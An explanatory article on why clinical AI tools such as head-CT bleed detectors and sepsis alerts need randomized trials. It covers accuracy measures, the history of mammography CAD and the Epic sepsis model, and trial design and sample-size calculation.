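# Randomized trials of clinical AI: why they are needed before adoption, and how decision support, triage and autonomous systems differ

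## What clinical AI tools do, and the roles they are given

Clinical AI tools use a trained model to analyse a patient's data, such as a scan, a heart tracing or the text of a medical record, and produce an output relevant to that patient's care. The model has learned from many earlier cases, usually ones for which doctors had already determined the answer. Some tools search breast X-rays for cancer, while others adjust an insulin pump through the day without anyone approving each dose.

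Developers usually justify a tool by its accuracy on stored cases, meaning how often its output agrees with a known diagnosis. This accuracy does not show whether patients do better once a hospital uses the tool. The standard way to find out is a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets care with or without the tool. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, counted 8,532 AI studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, through April 2026. Only 30.5% were randomized, and the median study enrolled 193 people. In 59% of the studies, the model ran on old records or silently alongside real care, so its output could not affect patients.

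Clinics can give the same AI model different jobs, and what a trial has to show depends on the job. Two hospitals can run the same software with the same accuracy and still expose their patients to quite different risks because they use it differently.

### One head scan, five roles

Suppose a 70-year-old man falls at home, hits his head and goes to an emergency department, where he has a CT scan, which uses X-rays to make cross-sectional images of his head. The doctors are worried about an intracranial haemorrhage, a bleed inside the skull that can raise the pressure on the brain and kill him. Ordinarily, a radiologist, a doctor who specializes in reading images, reads his scan when its turn comes and writes a report for the emergency doctor. Suppose the hospital also has a model that uses the scan to compute a score for how likely a bleed is. The hospital can use that score in at least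 five ways.

In the most modest role, the software outlines a suspicious area, and the radiologist sees the outline while reading the scan. US device regulators call this computer-aided detection, or CADe (RAPS, *From X-Rays to AI*). The radiologist still reads the whole scan and can dismiss a false mark or find an unmarked bleed. A patient whom the model misses should therefore be no worse off than without the software, provided that the radiologist reads unmarked scans as carefully as any others. Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022), in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*, call such tools "assistive". Their taxonomy, which the American Medical Association added to the US billing codes in January 2022, assumes that assistive software does not reduce the physician's work.

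Some tools give the radiologist a probability instead of a mark, such as an 80% chance that a scan shows a bleed. Software that assesses how likely a disease is, or what kind it is, is called computer-aided diagnosis (CADx). The radiologist can still overrule the software, but a number is harder to dismiss than an outline, and a probability of 3% may persuade a radiologist who is unsure about a thin bleed to rule it out wrongly. The patient's safety then depends on the reader's independent judgment. The reader may not be a radiologist, and an emergency doctor is presumably less able than a neuroradiologist to recognize a wrong probability. Novak et al. (2026) studied AI help for other clinicians who read head scans, in a setting where radiology services often cannot report in time. Their findings suggest that the help could make these readings safer and more accurate, but they call for prospective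 evaluation before adoption.

The score can also move the scan up the queue, which is called computer-aided triage and notification (CADt). As Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) describe in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, radiologists without the software read scans in order of arrival, except when a physician asks for an immediate reading. With it, they read flagged scans before unflagged ones, and urgent requests still go first. The radiologist may see only a flag on a list. Innolitics' *CuraRad-ICH* (2020), a reprint of the US clearance text for one triage tool for brain bleeds, limits the output to the case as a whole and rules out directing attention to any part of the image. A radiologist still opens every scan and so has the chance to correct every error. But if the software fails to flag our patient, he waits behind all the flagged scans, including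 false alarms, and on average he waits longer than he would have without the software.

The hospital could also take low-scoring scans off the list. The software would classify these scans as normal, and a normal report would go to the emergency doctor without a radiologist looking at the scan. High-scoring scans would still go to a radiologist. A missed patient may go home with a bleed, and nobody could notice until he gets worse and is scanned again. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* calls this type of arrangement "partially automated", meaning that the system's output is the decision except in certain cases that go to a human.

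Finally, the software may report a bleed, or no bleed, directly to the doctor treating the patient. False alarms then reach patients as well as misses, since the doctor may begin treating a bleed that is not there. The only remaining check is the doctor's own suspicion, which might be raised if the patient is drowsy or takes blood thinners. As an example of an autonomous service, Frank and colleagues describe software that examines the retina of a person with diabetes and reports on it with no physician involved at the time. They divide autonomy into three levels according to what a physician must do. At the lowest level, the software offers a diagnosis or a plan, and a physician has to act before anything happens. At the middle level, the software initiates the step and alerts the physician or offers a chance to override it. At the highest level, the software initiates the step, and a physician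 who disagrees has to take the initiative to stop it.

The boundaries between these classes are not firm. Frank and colleagues place software that quantifies something without interpreting it in a middle class, "augmentative", but they also list a likelihood of disease among the conclusions that an autonomous tool may reach. An 80% likelihood of disease can therefore belong to either class, depending on whether a clinician interprets it before anyone acts on it. Weissflog, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools for the detection*, identified 19 commercial tools for brain bleeds. Many of these combine detection with triage, measurement of blood volume, or both, so asking whether one works means asking about each function.

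### Accuracy in 1,000 patients

The usual accuracy measures are all calculated from one small table. In *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues (2025) pooled the published studies of commercial systems and found a sensitivity of 89.9% and a specificity of 95.1%. Rounded to 90% and 95%, these are realistic figures for an example in which 1,000 people have head scans and 100 of them have a bleed.

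| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the scan | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Software does not flag it | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags (90 of 100), and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software leaves unflagged (855 of 900, or 95%). Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, in this case a bleed (90 of 135, or 67%). A third of the flags are false, even though the software leaves 95% of patients without a bleed unflagged, because those patients outnumber the ones with a bleed nine to one.

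With Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and π for prevalence, the general formula is

PPV = (Se × π) / (Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)).

PPV depends heavily on prevalence. Among 1,000 patients of whom only 2% have a bleed, the same software would flag 18 of the 20 bleeds and 49 people without one, for a PPV of 27%. Alhasan and colleagues calculated PPVs between about 50% and 61% for unselected emergency patients, and above 85% for high-risk groups in which more than a third have a bleed. Specificity matters nearly as much. *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis*, a study of Viz.ai's tool on 4,203 scans, found a PPV of 81% because specificity was 98%, at a prevalence of 9.2%, close to the table's prevalence. Hall (2025), in *FDA Clears AI-Powered CT Triage Software for Intracranial Hemorrhage*, reported the US clearance of another triage tool, which has a specificity of 88.7%.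 That specificity would produce about 102 false alarms among the table's 900 people without a bleed, instead of 45.

In the bottom row of the table, 98.8% of the 865 scans the software did not flag show no bleed. Alhasan and colleagues take figures of this kind as support for using AI to rule bleeds out, which seems too quick because most people in the table had no bleed to begin with. A program that never flagged anyone would be right for 90% of them, or 99% where prevalence is 1%. The ten missed bleeds out of a hundred are more informative. Those ten people wait longer if the tool only reorders the queue, and no radiologist looks at their scans if it removes unflagged scans from the queue.

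The entries in the table also depend on the threshold. The model gives each scan a score, and someone has to set the threshold above which a scan gets a flag. A lower threshold catches more bleeds but raises more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the area beneath the line formed by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − Sp) at each possible threshold, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a bleed gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The research algorithms that Alhasan and colleagues pooled reached 0.93. That figure doesn't account for the prevalence of bleeds in a given hospital or the threshold the hospital will use, so a buyer can't work out from it how many alarms will be false or how many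 bleeds the software will miss.

The same product's sensitivity can also vary from study to study. Three studies of Aidoc's bleed detector, tabulated by Alhasan and colleagues, reported sensitivities of 89%, 87% and 68%. The mix of patients is one likely reason. The Viz.ai tool found 94% of bleeds within the brain tissue but only 44% of those in the brain's fluid-filled chambers, so a hospital where more of the bleeds are in the chambers will measure a lower sensitivity.

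### The role on the label and the role in practice

Staff do not always use a tool in the role its maker declared. In April 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to health care providers about triage software that flags brain scans for a possible blocked large artery, a cause of stroke. The letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), reported signs from real-world use that providers might not know what the software was for. The FDA reminded them that the software only prioritizes scans, that an unflagged scan may still show a blockage, and that an imaging physician must read every scan. It also warned that some products cover only certain arteries.

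A stroke team that gets the alerts by phone might come to rely on them too heavily. After some months in which the alerts have mostly been right, the team may treat the absence of one as a negative result and stand down before the radiologist has opened the scan. The scan is still in the queue, but the software has in effect ruled the patient out for the hour that mattered. Psychologists call the general tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence automation bias. Vivek Bansal, a doctor quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, instead attributed any over-reliance to teams trying to do right by the patient under tight time constraints. Clinicians may also use a medical product outside its labelled purpose, as BioWorld's *FDA advises on intended use of software* pointed out.

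Some researchers recommend using triage flags to guide treatment as well as the order in which scans are read. Alhasan and colleagues argue that in high-risk patients, where PPV exceeds 85%, emergency doctors and neurosurgeons can act on a flag while they wait for the radiologist, for example by giving drugs that reverse a blood thinner. By their figures, 10 to 15 of every 100 people treated this way would have no bleed. Clearance texts can exclude this use. Under the clearance for Annalise Enterprise, a stroke triage tool for head scans, its results are not to be used on their own for clinical decisions.

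### The vocabulary of trials

A randomized controlled trial assigns participants by chance either to the treatment under study or to a comparison group. This definition closely follows the plain-language glossary of CDISC (2025), which sets data standards for clinical research. Each group is called an arm. The control arm gets the comparison, which for an AI tool is usually ordinary care without it. The primary endpoint is the measure used to answer the trial's main question.

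A patient outcome is something that matters to the patient, such as death or disability. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's glossary, *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), defines a clinical outcome by how a person feels, functions or survives. Researchers use a surrogate endpoint in place of such an outcome because they expect it to predict benefit or harm.

*A Prospective Randomized Clinical Trial for Measuring Radiology Study Reporting Time* (2020) reports an early trial of Aidoc's software, which analysed emergency head CTs as they came off the scanner and flagged suspected bleeds. The researchers' system hid each flag with a probability of one half, and the scans with hidden flags formed the control arm. The researchers used time stamps from the hospital's computers to test whether the control scans had longer turnaround times. They also calculated the software's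 accuracy on 620 cases, treating the final radiology reports as correct, although radiologists had seen the flag when reading some of those cases.

Turnaround time is a surrogate endpoint here. A faster report helps the man who fell only if it leads to earlier treatment and the earlier treatment does him more good. The working group reserves the term "validated surrogate endpoint" for a measure backed by a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that changing it predicts a specific benefit to patients.

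## Why an accurate tool may not help patients

Several things have to happen before a tool can help a patient recover. The tool has to be right about new patients as well as the stored cases its developer tested it on. It has to find someone the clinician would otherwise have missed. The clinician then has to act on the output, treatment has to start in time, and the treatment has to work. A study of accuracy on stored cases tests only part of the first step.

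Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in their review of nursing research, *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*. A model that predicts which patients will deteriorate does not show what would happen if nurses acted on its predictions. They treat the model and the workflow around it as one intervention, so the same model may help in one hospital but not in another where the alert goes to someone who can't act on it.

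### From 18 correct flags to 0.2 deaths avoided

Suppose a hospital runs software that monitors patients' records for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Of 1,000 patients, 20 have sepsis. Staff working alone catch 14 of them. The software flags 18, a sensitivity of 90%, and its specificity is also 90%. These invented figures would make the software look accurate.

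| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis whom staff alone would miss | 6 |
| Of these, patients whom the software flags | 5 |
| Of these, patients on whose flags clinicians act | 3 |
| Of these, patients who get treatment in time | 2 |
| Deaths avoided, if timely treatment lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points | 0.2 |

The software also raises 98 false alarms among the 980 patients without sepsis. At this rate, the hospital would have to monitor 5,000 patients and deal with 490 false alarms to avoid one death.

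The steps multiply:

deaths avoided = 6 × 5/6 × 3/5 × 2/3 × 0.10 = 0.2.

If any factor is zero, the product is zero, however good the others are. A perfect model that flagged all six missed patients would raise the benefit from 0.2 to 0.24 deaths avoided. If clinicians instead acted on all five of the existing model's useful flags, the benefit would rise to 0.33, so this hospital would gain more by improving its response to alerts than by buying a more accurate model.

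Overall sensitivity is also a poor guide to how many missed patients a tool will find. A model with a sensitivity of 70% would flag 14 of the 20. Those could be the same 14 whom staff already catch, so that the model adds no new cases, or they could include all six missed patients, which is more than the model with 90% sensitivity would find. The number of new cases depends on whether the model relies on the same signs as the staff, and an accuracy study can't show that unless it also records what the clinicians knew at the time.

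The example assumes that staff still catch the same 14 patients, although the software flags only 13 of them. If staff took the missing flag as reassurance and treated the 14th patient too late, the number of deaths avoided would fall by 0.1, half of the hospital's gain. But flags might also speed up treatment for the other 13, a benefit the table leaves out.

The later steps are often weak in practice. Many medical trainees find existing sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful, according to *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*. This is unsurprising if most flags are false, as 98 of 116 are in the example. There may also be no effective treatment to give. According to *Predicting pediatric sepsis*, no targeted treatment yet lowers a child's risk of progressing from infection to sepsis, so an early prediction can at most lead staff to watch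 the child more closely and respond sooner. Timing also matters outside sepsis. LungIMPACT, a British randomized trial of AI that moves suspicious chest X-rays up the queue, measures how soon patients get a CT scan and a diagnosis.

### Why stored test cases mislead

Stored test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of patients with disease than a clinic sees. About five in 1,000 screening mammograms (breast X-rays) come from women with cancer, so a developer would need about 100,000 mammograms to get 500 with cancer. Collecting 500 mammograms with cancer and 500 normal ones is much cheaper. A tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a PPV of 90% on such a set, but only 16% among the 1,000 hospital patients above.

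The selection of test cases can also distort sensitivity and specificity. If the developer drops blurred images and cases on which experts disagreed, the remaining cases are easier to classify than those in the clinic. Radiologists who read the test set also know that it contains many cancers, so they may search harder or respond differently to the software's marks than they would in routine practice.

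Researchers score the software against a set of answers, called the reference standard, which may be wrong. No single test settles whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers apply a rule to the medical record. Wong, Currey and colleagues used a common rule, Sepsis-3, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). It requires signs of organ failure around the time when clinicians ordered both antibiotics and a culture, which tests body fluid for infection. They acknowledge that this rule leaves out patients with sepsis whom nobody treated. Those patients most need a tool's help. A study that uses the rule can show that a model flags patients before their doctors do, but not that it finds patients whom doctors miss altogether.

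How researchers count successes can change the result just as much. A sepsis model may rescore each patient every 15 minutes. Researchers can credit it with a success if any score during the stay crosses the threshold before sepsis begins, or judge each score by whether sepsis follows within a few hours. At the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues found a sensitivity of 60% and a PPV of 13% by the first method. At the same threshold, sensitivity was 25% and PPV was 2% when they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours. The second pair of figures is probably closer to the experience of staff who have to decide whether to go to the bedside now.

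A model's accuracy can also change because of dataset shift, a difference between the data developers built it on and the data it receives in use. For example, a hospital's patients may become sicker, its laboratories slower or its scanners newer. In a study of four US health systems, Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of sepsis cases required a score threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, on a scale of 0 to 100, even though each system had first tuned the model to its own past patients. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

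A tool can itself cause a shift. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, those orders may make the patient count as a sepsis case under the Sepsis-3 rule, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues thought this might have inflated the accuracy they measured, but they were somewhat reassured because sepsis was no more common after the new model arrived than before.

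### When finding more disease does not help

Some correct findings do patients no good because the disease would never have troubled them. This is called overdiagnosis. A standard example is ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells line a milk duct in the breast but have not spread beyond it. Some cases become invasive cancer and others never do, and doctors can't reliably predict which will. A woman whose DCIS would have stayed harmless may still have surgery. An accuracy study would count her diagnosis as a success because the abnormal cells were there.

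Other findings only bring the diagnosis forward. Suppose a cancer will kill a woman at 70 whatever her doctors do. If software finds it when she is 62 instead of her doctors diagnosing it at 65, her survival after diagnosis rises from five years to eight, but she lives no longer and spends three more years as a cancer patient.

A higher detection rate can come from early diagnosis that helps patients, from overdiagnosis, or from earlier diagnosis that does not change the outcome. To tell these apart, researchers have to follow patients and see whether fewer later develop advanced disease or die. This is why MASAI, a Swedish randomized trial of AI in breast screening, counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a negative screen and the next one due.

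### History: computer-aided detection in US mammography

In 1998 the FDA approved the first CADe software for mammograms, which marked suspicious areas for the radiologist to judge. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) recounts that the early evidence came from laboratory studies of selected mammograms, in which the software marked a high share of the cancers. In 2001, radiologists used CADe for less than 5% of US screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. CADe cost the country more than $400 million a year.

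The first large body of evidence from ordinary practice was discouraging. Seven of 43 mammography facilities in three states introduced computer-aided detection (CADe) between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. The cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the later figure is based on only 156 women with cancer, so the increase could easily be due to chance, though a real improvement is also possible.

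NEJM Clinician summarizes an analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres between 1998 and 2006. At the centres that adopted computer-aided detection (CADe) software, the share of women called back for more tests rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, while sensitivity did not change.

Lehman and colleagues addressed two possible objections to these studies, that the radiologists were still learning to use the software and that many of the mammograms were on film. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CADe and 129,807 read without it, from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference.

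Radiologists with CADe found more DCIS than those without it (1.2 cases per 1,000 against 0.9), but no more invasive cancer (2.9 against 3.0). The extra DCIS could equally reflect earlier diagnosis or overdiagnosis, and these data are not enough to tell which.

Among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CADe and some without, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3% against 89.6%). Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup analysis and the mammograms were not randomly assigned to be read with or without CADe. One possible reason for the lower sensitivity is that radiologists trust unmarked areas too much. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier reader study in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible growth abnormal if the software had not marked it.

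Lehman and colleagues use arithmetic to explain how software that marked so many cancers in the laboratory could fail to help in the clinic. For every 1,000 women, CADe would at best lead radiologists to one extra cancer, but it would also make between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks. The radiologist would have to act on the one mark that mattered and dismiss thousands of others that looked much like it. This corresponds to the case in the sepsis example where the model flagged the missed patient but the clinician did not act.

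All these US studies were observational, so differences between clinics or patients could have hidden a small benefit. A large European trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), randomized 31,057 women to test whether one reader with CADe could match two readers. Most American clinics instead wanted to know whether a radiologist does better with the software than without it.

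In The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (2015), Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, called for Medicare to stop covering the software. Clinics kept using it, and *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* reports that it has been used on 92% of US screening mammograms since 2016. *Expanding Horizons* explains that programmers of the older software had to define what a suspicious spot looks like, whereas newer models learn this from examples. The old results are therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of today's tools, but much better evidence that a tool can pass its laboratory tests, win approval and payment, and spread across a country before anyone knows whether it helps patients.

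### History: the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose medical records software runs in many US hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 at three sites.

In 2021 a University of Michigan team published an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The paper reports an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. At the usual alert threshold, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (sensitivity 33%), and about seven in eight of its alerts were false (PPV 12%). *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* later quoted both percentages. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

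Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it relied on billing codes to define sepsis, which the team considered too imprecise to matter to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert that depends on the order comes too late to be of much use.

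Later tests of the model gave widely varying results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65, with results that differed far more between hospitals than chance would explain. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from external tests ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The average is therefore a poor guide to how well the model will perform at a particular hospital.

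Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. It is a different kind of model, trained on the Sepsis-3 definition, and hospitals can tune it to their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the first version.

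The second version of the sepsis model performed better than the first when Wong and colleagues tested both on the same 227,091 hospital visits. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, roughly double the share with the first version. The second version also flagged patients a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

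But the 60% does not cover all patients with sepsis. The second version is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded anyone who developed sepsis within that hour without one. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the rest catches about 42% of all cases. Staff would also have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. It is unknown whether fewer patients die as a result, because the study was not designed to measure that.

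### What recent sepsis trials found

Trials of other sepsis alerts show that accuracy does not guarantee a benefit to patients. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports a trial of machine-learning alerts in four children's emergency departments, which switched the alerts on at different, randomly chosen times. Within an hour of suspecting sepsis, staff gave antibiotics and fluids to 39.0% of the children with the alerts and 38.9% without them. The alerts also did not reduce the number of children who went into shock. Staff found the alerts valuable and unobtrusive, and the departments were still using them six months later, but staff approval was not evidence of a benefit. The analysis included only 1,331 children, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

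*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* describes a trial of a much cruder tool that did better. The alert, tested on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals, used a simple bedside score instead of a learned model. Researchers first ran it silently, then revealed it to staff ward by ward, in random order. Patient Safety Learning's summary (2024) reports significantly fewer deaths in hospital within 90 days. Learned models can be considerably more accurate than this score, as one was in a Thai trial. The Saudi trial shows that an alert can save lives without being especially accurate, but not that simple scores beat learned models, because it compared the score with no screening and involved different patients.

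*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes two randomized trials in which patients got antibiotics sooner. In one, conducted in Thailand, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, although the median wait fell by only four minutes. The other trial, with 598 emergency patients, paired a warning flag with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (a median of 24.1 days against 22.5). Involving the pharmacist may have mattered as much as the flag, because a pharmacist could get the drug to the patient.

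Better compliance with a treatment standard may also leave patient outcomes unchanged. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* reports a trial among 66 emergency physicians in San Diego. A language model reviewed the records of patients with sepsis, and physicians in one arm got prompt feedback on their care. Those physicians complied better with the official standard for treating sepsis. Compliance improved most on a requirement about intravenous fluids, and meeting that requirement depends partly on what physicians write down. Intensive care admissions and deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly between the arms.

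Other claims about deaths rest on studies without randomization. In May 2026 HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* announced the clearance of the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System, developed at Johns Hopkins University. The 2026 review describes a study in which this system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The study's main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they got antibiotics, and the death rate was lower among those whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly. But clinicians may respond fastest when the ward is quiet or the illness is easy to recognize, and those patients might have done better even without an alert.

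## What randomization adds, and how a trial of an AI tool is designed

When staff, managers or circumstances decide which patients get care with an AI tool, those patients might have done better even without it. The same doubt applies to the Johns Hopkins sepsis study. Randomization removes this doubt by leaving the decision to chance.

### Why simpler comparisons mislead

Suppose a hospital switches on a sepsis alert in January, and the death rate among its emergency patients falls from 4% the year before to 3% the year after. The alert may have saved lives, but the hospital may also have hired more nurses that year, or that winter's flu may have been milder. If managers bought the alert because the previous year had been unusually bad, the death rate would probably have fallen even without it, since a more ordinary year usually follows a very bad one.

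An alert can also change which patients count as having the disease. Suppose staff used to diagnose sepsis in 100 patients a year, of whom 20 died. With the alert, they also diagnose 25 milder cases in people who would have recovered anyway. The death rate among diagnosed patients falls from 20% to 16%, although 20 people still die.

Researchers can instead compare hospitals that have the alert with hospitals that do not, over the same months, so that both groups go through the same flu season. But the first hospitals to buy a new tool often have more money, better record systems and a senior doctor who already cares about sepsis, so their patients might do better even without the alert. Researchers can adjust for a hospital's size and staffing, but hardly anyone records how committed its doctors are to improving sepsis care.

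Randomization assigns the tool by chance, regardless of how sick a patient is or how keen a hospital is to use it. The two arms will therefore be alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, and they run at the same time. Any difference in outcomes then comes from either the tool or luck, and statistical methods can estimate how large a difference luck is likely to produce.

Randomization balances the arms only on average, so they can differ substantially by chance when there are few units to allocate. If researchers randomize six hospitals, three to each arm, there is a 10% chance that the three keenest end up in the same arm. With hundreds of units, an imbalance this large becomes very unlikely.

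Some clinicians in the tool arm will ignore the tool, and researchers can also lose the benefit of randomization if they exclude those clinicians' patients from the analysis. Clinicians who ignore alerts may be busier or more experienced than the rest, so excluding their patients could bring back the differences that randomization removed. The usual remedy is an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every patient in the arm they were assigned to.

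### What to randomize

In a drug trial, researchers measure the health of the patient who takes the drug. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) points out that an AI tool that advises clinicians is different, because the clinician sees the output but the outcome is measured in the patient. Researchers therefore have to choose whether to randomize patients, clinicians or larger units. The main risk is contamination, which occurs when the tool affects the care of people in the control arm.

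| Unit | What happens | How contamination can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The software shows its output for some patients and hides it for others | The same clinician treats both groups and applies lessons from the tool to control patients |
| Clinician | Each clinician always has the tool or never has it | Colleagues discuss cases, and one patient may see clinicians from both arms |
| Day | The tool is on for everyone on some days and off on others | Clinicians remember what they learned, and patients stay in hospital from one day to the next |
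| Clinic or hospital | The whole site has the tool or does not | Staff or patients move between sites |
| Stepped rollout | All sites start without the tool and switch it on in random order | Staff at waiting sites hear about the tool and change their practice early |

Learning is the hardest form of contamination to prevent when researchers randomize patients. A radiologist who has watched software mark thin bleeds along the inside of the skull may start looking there on every scan. Control patients then get better care than they would have without the trial, and the tool appears less useful than it is. A radiologist who has come to depend on the marks may instead read less carefully when they are missing, which worsens care in the control arm and exaggerates the tool's benefit.

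With triage software, patients in one arm can affect those in the other even if clinicians learn nothing from the tool. When a flagged scan in the tool arm moves up a shared queue, the control scans it passes wait longer. The difference between the arms then includes a delay that the trial imposed on control patients.

Randomizing by day keeps the queue the same for everyone at any given time, but the same clinicians work in both arms. To keep most control-arm clinicians from seeing the tool, a trial has to randomize whole sites. Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomizing groups or sites when clinicians influence each other's opinion of the tool, or when patients compete for something scarce. For example, a tool that sends more people to intensive care may leave no bed for a control patient.

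A stepped rollout suits a hospital group that has decided to install the tool everywhere but can't do so at once. The Saudi sepsis trial introduced its tool this way, ward by ward. Most of the data with the tool come from later months than the data without it, so other changes over time can look like effects of the tool, as in a before-and-after study. But during a stepped rollout, some sites have switched while others have not, so analysts can estimate the trend and subtract it.

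Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of people making decisions with and without algorithms, published from January 2023 to June 2026. About half were in medicine, and three-quarters took place in laboratories or used written cases. Researchers randomized the decision-makers in 69% of the trials, individual decisions in 19% and groups of decision-makers in 4%. Most of the rest had no randomization, because the same people worked first without the algorithm and then with it.

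### How many patients a trial needs

The number of patients depends on how common the outcome is and how much the tool changes it. Let p₁ be the share of patients with a bad outcome in the control arm and p₂ the share in the tool arm. The standard formula for the number of patients in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%: if the tool has no effect, only one trial in 20 will find a statistically significant difference. The figure 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which means that if the tool really does change the outcome from p₁ to p₂, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it. For a fall in deaths from 4% to 3%, the calculation is

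n = 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0291) / 0.0001 ≈ 5,300.

The trial therefore needs about 10,600 patients in all. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a smaller benefit requires far more patients. Detecting a fall from 4% to 3.5% would require about 22,700 patients in each arm. Detecting a rise in the share of patients with an abnormal finding from 30% to 40% would require about 350 in each arm, which helps explain why researchers often choose detection as the primary endpoint.

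Randomizing clinics increases these numbers because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. They share doctors, equipment and a neighbourhood, so the hundredth patient from a clinic adds less information than the first patient from a new one. The intracluster correlation (ICC) measures this similarity as the share of all variation in the outcome that lies between clinics. With m patients from each clinic, researchers multiply the sample size by the design effect:

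design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

An ICC of 0.01 means that only 1% of the variation lies between clinics. With 100 patients per clinic, the design effect is then 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99, so the trial needs about twice the sample size. The trial with death as its outcome would need about 10,500 patients in each arm instead of 5,300, or about 105 clinics in each arm.

Recruiting more patients at the same clinics has limited benefit. With 1,000 patients per clinic, the design effect is about 11, and each arm needs about 58,000 patients from 58 clinics. However large the clinics are, the number of clinics needed in each arm can't fall below n × ICC, which is 53 here. A trial of this kind with ten hospitals in each arm could not reach 80% power, however many patients it enrolled. The same arithmetic applies when researchers randomize clinicians, since each clinician's patients also form a cluster.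 Stepped rollouts need a different calculation because each site also serves as its own control.

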